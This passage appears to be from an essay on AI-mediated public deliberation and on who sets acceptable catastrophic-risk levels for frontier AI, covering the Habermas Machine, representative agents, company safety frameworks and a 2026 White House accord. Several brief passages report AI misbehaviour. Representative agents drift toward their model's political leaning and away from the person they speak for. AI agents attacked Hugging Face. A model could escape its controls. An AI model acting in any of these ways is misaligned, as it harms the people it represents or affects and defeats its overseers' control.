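The team measured division by the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position and the percentage that disagreed, so a higher score means less division. A group split four to one scores 60 (80 minus 20). Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides moves a five-person group by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to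 39 per cent.

Tessler and colleagues attribute the change to mediation, because scores did not change in a further 75 groups whose members saw one another's opinions without a mediator. But members of these groups only read and rated what the others had written, and could not ask questions or reply. The comparison therefore shows that the machine had more effect than reading others' opinions, but it does not test whether the machine had more effect than discussion.

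A group can become less divided because its minority gives in. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Dissenters made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and they had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The measure records only where a statement falls on the line, so if an organic grower opposes the crop because of its pollen, a statement could move towards her side without mentioning pollen.

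The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and set aside no time for establishing facts, whereas the Danish panels spent most of their time doing so. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement.

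### The critics

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández objects that nobody in this process deliberates, because participants act only four times, writing twice and evaluating statements twice, always alone. Suppose an organic grower writes that pollen will cost her certification, and a farmer writes that pollen doesn't travel that far. Neither has to answer the other. The machine might produce a sentence they both accept, perhaps that growers deserve protection from contamination, without reducing their disagreement about the pollen.

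His other main complaint is that the machine is designed to produce agreement. In a real discussion, participants may discover that two positions are irreconcilable and still learn a good deal. The machine always returns a statement, and its designers trained it to maximise endorsement. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas, who wanted speakers to be open to agreement but did not consider a discussion without it a failure. Habermas also held that any conclusion, and even the rules of the discussion, should remain open to challenge.

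Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse one because it describes their disagreement fairly. This answers part of the complaint, since a ministry would learn something from a statement that three people want a licence and two fear for their livelihoods. But seeking endorsement also favours vague wording. Five people could approve a statement that the crop needs "proper safeguards" while each meaning something different by it.

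Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian. That is true of a 2022 predecessor, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. The later version counts rankings instead, which makes it less utilitarian but just as aggregative. Suppose three people would rate statement A at 6 out of 7 and the other two would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 5. B has the higher average, 5 against 4, but A wins a vote by three to two. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* defends rankings on the grounds that nobody can compare the strength of two people's preferences and that averages reward people who exaggerate. But a ranking can't show how strongly the two dissenters object, so they depend more on their written criticisms.

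Someone also has to choose the questions. In the experiment, a language model generated them from 175 examples written by the designers, who then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions. His objection is therefore more to the experiment than to the tool, but a company running such a process would also be tempted to choose convenient topics.

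In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand one another. If those are among the benefits of deliberation, the experiments cannot show that the machine provides them. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less carefully if they think a machine is neutral. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of the system's design, including how it ranks statements.

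### The defence and its concessions

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* begins with a case in which human deliberation worked but took 20 years. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States objected to the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates went through many rounds of consultation and helped produce a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised. Some of the people who raised the problem presumably died before they could benefit from the solution, so faster deliberation would be a serious advantage.

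The essay presents AI mediation as a possible way around Fishkin's conflict between equality, deliberation and mass participation. Tessler and colleagues calculated that a newer model could process about a thousand opinions at once, but they tested groups of at most five. It may be much easier to find a statement that satisfies five people than one that satisfies a thousand.

The defence is strongest on the voting rule. When a human chair sums up a meeting, nobody can inspect how she weighed each person's views. The Habermas Machine combines rankings by a published formula, and a group that wanted to give minorities more weight could choose a different one. But the formula is applied to predicted rankings. If the model predicts one member's preferences no better than chance, that member in effect has no vote in the simulated election. She can still rank the statements that reach her, but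 one she would have preferred may not be among them.

The essay concedes that this could happen. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English or another language, or who struggle to put their views into words. It adds that the models' opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce, and calls for tools to monitor whether a mediator treats people fairly. The farm worker who could not explain her distrust of the crop would have the same difficulty with a model, and would find it harder than at a hearing to see that she had been misunderstood.

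### Minorities in machine summaries

Many organisers want a language model to summarise thousands of comments, which is a simpler task than mediating. Zhu and colleagues tested 18 models on this task in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). They collected opinions from about 3,000 people on ten questions, had other people judge the summaries, and found that the models tended to under-represent minority positions.

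The result seems to conflict with the extra weight that dissenters had in the Habermas Machine's revised statements. A likely explanation is that an ordinary summary has no vote or round of criticism, so the people it leaves out cannot object. If three of a hundred comments come from beekeepers, a model can omit them and still describe most of the comments accurately. That would be a small error in a poll but could be a large one in a deliberation, because the strength of a reason does not depend on how many people give it, and the beekeepers may be the only people who have noticed what happens to the hives.

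### Agents that argue for people

The Habermas Machine still requires each person to write and vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent instead interviews a person about a topic in AI safety, then represents that person in a written discussion with other agents, while another AI system drafts the policy.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. One proposed rule, modelled on protections for human whistleblowers, would protect agents that report other agents' misconduct. But every discussion stopped at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To produce disagreement, the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, these were consent for the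 use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

A budget makes influence measurable. For each person, the researchers added up the differences between what that person wanted and what the group decided, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each priority would score 100 − (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) / 2, or 80.

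Anthis and colleagues varied the behavior of AI agents representing simulated people in 5,947 discussions. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating the desired figures also helped, and stating them honestly helped more than exaggerating them. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent used structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

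This design removes some of the inequality that Strodtbeck found among jurors, because text and aliases hide a speaker's sex, accent and job, and each agent sent one message per round. It also introduces new inequalities. A seed company could pay for the most persuasive model and instruct it to concede nothing, while an organic grower used a free one with its default settings. If everyone learned the same tactics, the advantage might disappear, but the discussion would become a contest between agents that write at length and refuse to concede, which is closer to bargaining than to reasoning.

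Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order.

| Process | What the person did | What the AI systems did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued about the budget | Four agents played other people and argued back | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview | An agent argued for the person with other agents | 6.9 |
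| Single AI | Gave an interview | One system wrote the budget, using four invented interviews as well | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. The researchers emphasise that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent when people compared the three processes side by side, and 40 per cent for the ratings they gave during each process. The agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in procedural fairness, and their remaining disadvantage was not statistically significant.

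The label "direct discussion" is misleading, because participants talked only with four AI agents playing invented people. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that or an agent. They had not tried such a discussion in the study, so their answers are weak evidence of how agents compare with a citizens' panel.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained the agent "was steamrolled". Eighty per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues mention earlier research in which agents with opposed political positions drifted towards the underlying model's political leaning as a debate went on. A person could therefore approve her agent's opening message and still be represented by an agent that later changed sides for no good reason.

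Anthis and colleagues see the greatest promise for agents in discussions that people could not join themselves, because the subject is too technical or depends on information that companies and governments keep secret. Agents also raise the hardest problem of legitimacy in these discussions. If the seed company showed confidential trial data to the agents and the grower's agent then dropped her objection, she could not see the data or judge whether the concession was sensible. This is the blind deference that Lafont objected to in citizens' panels, except that the grower would be deferring to a program.

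### Hearing the other side after losing

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked whether AI could help people accept decisions that go against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. The team, which included Michiel Bakker, one of the designers of the Habermas Machine, tried to show each person why others disagreed rather than look for agreement.

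Some participants spoke to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their opinions on work. A language model then estimated how strongly each interviewee would support three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and placed everyone on a map. Its estimates were 82 per cent accurate on average, and interviewees could correct their own. Users of the map had to look at three people with low, medium and high support, and could hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

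The researchers assigned 181 people to use the interview, the map, both or neither, and told everyone that the decision had gone against them. Among people who had no interview, those who used the map trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and understood it better, by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that was weaker. Support for the policies themselves did not measurably change, so people accepted the decision more while still disagreeing with it, as losers' consent requires.

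The effect was much smaller among people who had given an interview. The estimates imply that the map raised their trust by about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and took the defeat harder. The smaller effect matters in practice because a real system would need interviews to fill the map.

The design also shows how far perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy. To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers selected which profiles appeared on the map so that average support matched the announced result. People who favoured a higher minimum wage saw mostly profiles that opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was reasonable for an experiment, but the map increased trust in a majority the researchers had arranged, and a dishonest ministry could do the same.

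Some participants still wanted more than a count of supporters. One said of the explanation that most people had supported a proposal, "That's not a reason." Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their system had no back-and-forth or expert evidence and cannot replace a full deliberative process.

### What software can supply and what it replaces

These systems do best on equal access, because everyone gets the same time to write, nobody interrupts, and a farm worker can criticise the crop without her employer present. They could also improve access to information if organisers added balanced evidence, which the Habermas Machine experiments left out.

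The case is weaker on the exchange of reasons. A machine that searches for statements everyone might accept does not fully apply Cohen's test of possible agreement, because it predicts approval from the opinions people already hold. Its predictions don't show whether people would accept a statement for good reasons, or would still accept it after being challenged. On Manin's account, people form their will through deliberation. An agent that argues for someone takes over that process, so she may receive a decision without having worked out what she thinks of it.

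Software also removes the obligation to justify a demand to the person it affects. A farmer who must explain to a grower in person why she should accept the losses his pollen causes may find that he can't, and offer to plant further away. If he explains it only to software, the software may only rephrase the same demand more politely.

A citizens' panel could avoid much of this loss by using the machine as a drafting assistant. Its members could argue, ask the machine for a statement of where they stood, and then dispute it line by line. Tessler and colleagues also recommend placing their system inside a larger deliberative process. But neither they nor Anthis and colleagues compared their systems with a well-run discussion among people, so their experiments cannot show how much a group loses by skipping that discussion.

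## Who decides how much frontier AI risk to accept, 2024 to 2026

Better tools for deliberation are of little use if the public isn't asked about the decisions that matter most. AI companies have consulted the public about how chatbots should behave, but they have mostly decided for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. They make these decisions under promises they made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

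### How companies set their thresholds

Sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Each also promised not to develop or deploy a system if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

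According to a UK government press release, companies would take input on these thresholds from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate". Under that wording, nobody has to ask the public, and each company can decide whom to trust. At Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies still applied thresholds differently. Some treat a threshold as the point to stop, and others as the point to add safeguards.

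Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Raman and colleagues note that such a threshold still contains an implicit judgement about acceptable risk. OpenAI's framework defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not specify what probability of such a harm would be acceptable.

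*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that none stated a risk tolerance in terms of both severity and probability. Almost every company scored zero on whether it had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent on this criterion for referring to research and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves the public.

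The review covers only written commitments, so a company that consulted people without mentioning it in its framework would also score zero. But a company uses its framework to tell outsiders how it will make these decisions, so an unrecorded consultation would do little for its legitimacy. The review predates the new version of Anthropic's policy published in February 2026.

Older industries set risk limits differently from frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to at most one per billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

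Ziosi and colleagues treat the equivalent question for frontier AI as an open problem, and include affected members of the public among those who should work on it. One difficulty is that many developers measure only *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's latest model. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the accepted risk could reach 2.6 times the original after ten releases, even though each company accepted only small increases.

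The choice of participants can also change which risks count as intolerable. The first draft of Raman and colleagues' recommendations, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. The final version added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, partly because of a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The workshop participants were invited specialists, and a panel of ordinary citizens might have changed the list again.

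### A release decision under three conceptions

Suppose a company has built a model that would speed up drug research but might also help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. An attack would kill about 10,000 people. The company's scientists put the chance of an attack in the year after release at 1 in 100,000, while outside evaluators put it at 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 by the company's estimate and 10 by the evaluators'. Both teams have seen the same test results, but they disagree about how much the model would help a novice and how many people would attempt an attack.

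| Conception | Input | Output | Claim to legitimacy | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | Votes or poll answers | A yes or no, or a maximum acceptable risk | Everyone whose life is at stake counts equally | Many of those at risk had no vote, or the answer depended on the wording |
| Interest-based | Demands from affected groups, each with something to withhold | Release on negotiated conditions | The terms of the contest were fair | An affected group was absent or powerless, or nobody can enforce the deal |
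| Discursive | Evidence and reasons that others can challenge | A decision, or a general limit, with published reasons | The people affected could accept the reasons | The decisive evidence was secret, or the people affected could not reply |

### What polls can say about acceptable risk

Equal votes are easier to justify here than they were for the modified oilseed rape. The crop could have ruined organic growers but posed little risk to shoppers, so giving everyone an equal vote ignored how much more the growers stood to lose. Nearly everyone stands to lose the same in a pandemic, although people waiting for a new drug have more to gain from the model.

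The Pew Research Center reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of AI in daily life", while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. That question covers everything from job applications to homework, so the result is weak evidence of how concerned people are about catastrophic risk.

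The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a more relevant question in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. But a company could not use this answer to decide whether to release the model. If "proven safe" means no risk at all, both estimates rule the model out, but no aircraft could meet that standard either. If it means "safe enough", the question does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which is the number in dispute.

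Poll results also depend on the wording of the question and the answers offered. In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it framed the question. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support in a survey that offered a neutral answer, which 20 per cent chose. A campaigner could truthfully cite either a narrow or a comfortable majority. The neutral option may not explain the whole gap, because the surveys differed in other ways too.

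Most respondents have also had little reason to study the subject. People asked what they would pay to save birds gave much the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, and people might well react to a risk of 1 in 1,000 much as they would to 1 in 100,000. Opinion may also have changed since these polls, which all came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

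A better ballot would ask each person for the highest yearly risk they would accept in return for the model's benefits. The answers all fall on one scale, so the median is a natural choice for the group. Suppose five people answer zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 500, almost entirely because of the last person's answer.

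The company's estimate would just meet that limit, and the evaluators' estimate would exceed it a hundredfold. A second vote on which team was right would not help much, because voters would rely on the same two reports. Even a perfectly run ballot in the United States would leave out most of the people an epidemic could reach.

### The White House accord as a bargain

Someone with an interest-based view would expect the level of risk to emerge from negotiation, and would have a recent example to examine. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

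- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from both.

The accord let the government say it had responded to a series of AI safety failures, and it let the companies avoid new legal duties for now. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing".

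The government gave up and asked for very little. Its main bargaining power was the threat of regulation, and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. But Trump had promised that same day not to "stifle" AI, which made the threat less credible. The companies could reasonably conclude that refusing stricter terms would have no consequences.

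The accord's wording reflects that weakness. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former member of the team that negotiates security agreements for the American committee on foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and develop standards.

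Other critics point to gaps in the accord's provisions for auditing and oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, companies don't have to publish their audit results. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

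In the release case, the outside evaluators would report their estimate of 1 in 1,000 to a committee of the company's board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems the evaluators identify, but the accord sets no level of risk at which the company must hold the model back. The directors could decide that the company's own scientists were right and approve the release, and the public might never learn that anyone had disagreed.

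The list of signatories is also short. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon have their own safety frameworks. Nobody signed on behalf of workers, patients, the organisations that AI agents had attacked or people in other countries. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, who thought the signatories had in effect agreed "not to give the public a voice".

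A follower of Schumpeter would reply that the public was represented by a president it had elected and could hold responsible in elections. This answer is fair but incomplete for Americans, since few of them can have chosen how to vote because of a policy on AI audits. It does not cover people in other countries, who did not vote for him.

The accord still has some value because it commits rival companies, at least in principle, to outside evaluation, which many of them had avoided or left optional. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". Two weeks earlier he had asked for much more, including legally required audits and evaluators permanently based inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI had written that "Dario is right". None of these proposals reached the final text. Because the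 accord needed every party's signature, it could go only as far as the most reluctant party would accept, and that party may have been the government.

People who had no part in these decisions can apply pressure in other ways. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues report. That is a small sum for a company such as Anthropic, which set out a path to a value of over $2 trillion in its leaked share prospectus. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could decline to take that risk, a choice that most of the people exposed to it do not have.

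### Obstacles to public reasoning about a release

A deliberative democrat would want a panel to hear both teams explain their estimates, question them and publish its reasons. This would be harder than it was at the Danish conferences on gene technology.

The company owns the test results and may not want rivals to see them. That is a weak reason to exclude a panel, since juries hear trade secrets in commercial disputes and courts can order jurors not to disclose them. But outsiders who can't see the evidence can't judge the panel's reasons, which strengthens Lafont's objection to blind deference. An AI representative could examine the data for a citizen, but she would still have to trust its conclusion.

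Some of the evidence is itself dangerous. A panel can decide how much risk is worth taking without seeing a recipe for a pathogen, just as a jury can convict a bomb-maker without learning to build a bomb. This is harder if the two teams disagree because of one step in the recipe. Scientists with security clearance could jointly state what they agree on and why they differ, but the panel would have to rely on their account of that step.

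Time is a more serious obstacle. The French climate convention ran for more than eight months. A company that waited that long might lose its customers to a rival with a more dangerous model, and the delay would then have made nobody safer. Consulting the panel at release may also be too late. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. Someone could steal the model, or it could escape its controls, before the panel first met.

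Citizens' panels have always heard competing witnesses, so they can deliberate even when experts disagree. Usually they can ask which experts have been right before, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI-enabled pandemics. The panel could still compare the teams' methods, look for conflicts of interest and ask each team what evidence would change its mind. It could then reasonably conclude that the company had not justified its lower figure, even if it could not say what the right figure was.

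Finally, an epidemic would cross borders. Habermas's principle requires that the reasons for a release be acceptable to everyone it might affect, including a nurse in Lagos who has never used the model. An American panel could consider her interests, but she could not correct it if it misunderstood them. An American vote or bargain would also exclude her, so all three conceptions face this problem.

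A panel could avoid most of the delay by deliberating on general rules before a particular model is ready. It would also need less secret evidence, because it can discuss how much risk to allow without examining any one company's test results.

### Four tasks for citizens' assemblies

An August 2026 proposal develops this idea by separating four tasks that people often group as "AI governance". It gives citizens' assemblies a role in three of them. The right-hand column shows how each task applies to the imaginary model.

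| Task | Role of the assembly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating values | Decide what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear | Limit the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack to 1 in 5,000 |
| Diagnosing an incident | None, because specialists do this | Engineers find out whether the model helped an attacker |
| Responding to an emergency | Set limits in advance on what officials may do | Officials may suspend the model for 14 days, but must then justify it in court |
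| Reviewing conduct | Judge afterwards whether institutions acted within accepted rules | Ask whether the company and the officials kept to the limits |

An assembly is poorly suited to diagnosis because it works slowly, its members lack technical training, and briefing them could spread hazardous information. It is better suited to stating values, which isn't urgent and gives specialists no greater authority. The French convention did something similar when it took a fixed emissions target and worked out which burdens would be fair. Limits agreed beforehand let officials act quickly in an emergency without giving them unlimited discretion.

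This arrangement resembles Christiano's division between citizens who choose aims and experts who choose means, and it works well when experts broadly agree on the facts. If every competent team put the risk at around 1 in 100,000, below the assembly's limit of 1 in 5,000, the company could release the model.

The limit does not resolve the disputed case, because the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is well within it and the evaluators' estimate of 1 in 1,000 is five times the limit. If the two estimates are combined, the result depends on the method. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the limit, so the company could not release the model. Their geometric average, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit, so it could. Statisticians have arguments for each method. Whoever chooses between them therefore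 decides whether the company may release the model, although the assembly was supposed to have decided how much risk to accept.

The assembly could close this gap by also deciding what happens when experts disagree. For example, it could require the company to act on the highest estimate from any accredited team, or allow a release if two out of three independent teams put the risk below the limit. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether it is worse to delay a useful drug or to permit an attack, which is a value judgement like the others and one the panel can make without understanding virology.

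Acting on the highest estimate gives a single pessimistic team a veto, while relying on a majority of three teams offers little protection if the company chooses all three. Somebody therefore has to accredit the evaluators, and the obvious candidate would be a regulator that the company does not pay. Both the industry and its critics will try to influence the accreditation.

A numerical limit may also be the wrong kind. Raman and colleagues point out that risk estimates for rare and novel catastrophes can vary too widely to provide a clear line. The assembly might instead forbid a release until outside testers had tried for a fixed period to get dangerous help from the model and failed. But it would need scientists to advise whether such a test was a good guide to the real danger, and it might want to change the condition after hearing their answer. Citizens and experts would therefore need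 to confer repeatedly, as *Understanding Risk* recommended, rather than have citizens state their values once at the start.

The assembly would also have to specify what the limit covers. If six companies each released a model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of enabling an attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1 in 830 a year. Members who thought they had accepted a 1 in 5,000 risk might be dismayed to learn that they had allowed this higher combined risk.

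Disputed facts also affect the other tasks. Officials who may suspend a model only on "credible evidence" of danger need to know whose evidence counts. When the assembly later reviews an outbreak, specialists may still disagree about whether the model contributed to it. The assembly could then judge what the company knew and did at the time, much as a court does in a negligence case. That would provide useful accountability, but it could clear a company whose model had caused the deaths or blame one whose model had not.

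People outside the assembly also need a reason to accept its limit. An elected parliament could debate the recommendation and write it into law, and voters could later replace the members who adopted it. This would answer much of Lafont's objection within one country, but no parliament represents everyone the model puts at risk.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to bring citizens' deliberation into international decisions. It proposes community assemblies in many places and global deliberation among citizens, with a central role for both in AI governance. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, runs the campaign's interim secretariat. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation.

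In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It scheduled workshops for September in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit communities could use to run their own assemblies.

A global process would greatly change who gets a say. A random sample of 1,000 of the world's people would include about 40 Americans, whereas all six companies that signed the White House accord are American. A particular nurse in Lagos would probably not be chosen, but people in similar circumstances would be, and they could tell the other participants what a pandemic does to a hospital with too few beds.

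Local assemblies are cheaper and can include far more people, but someone has to combine their conclusions. A meeting in Kampala might discuss jobs while one in Delhi discussed surveillance, without either mentioning pathogens. Letting each assembly choose its own topics is useful for learning what worries people about AI. To set a limit on catastrophic risk, however, the assemblies would need to consider the same question and similar evidence, which would give considerable influence to the organisers who wrote the question.

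Organised groups are also driving the campaign, and their priorities may differ from those of the citizens they want to involve. This is a reason to let participants change the agenda, but not to reject the campaign, since somebody has to start it.

The larger difficulty is linking the assemblies' recommendations to a decision. Denmark's panels had some influence because their organisers worked closely with parliament, while participants in "GM Nation?" suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The Global Dialogue cannot order a company to withhold a model, but participating governments could promise in advance to answer the assemblies' recommendations in writing and give reasons for any they reject. Companies would still decide whether to release their models, but a government that wanted to bind them would have a limit, already argued in public, that it could put into law.
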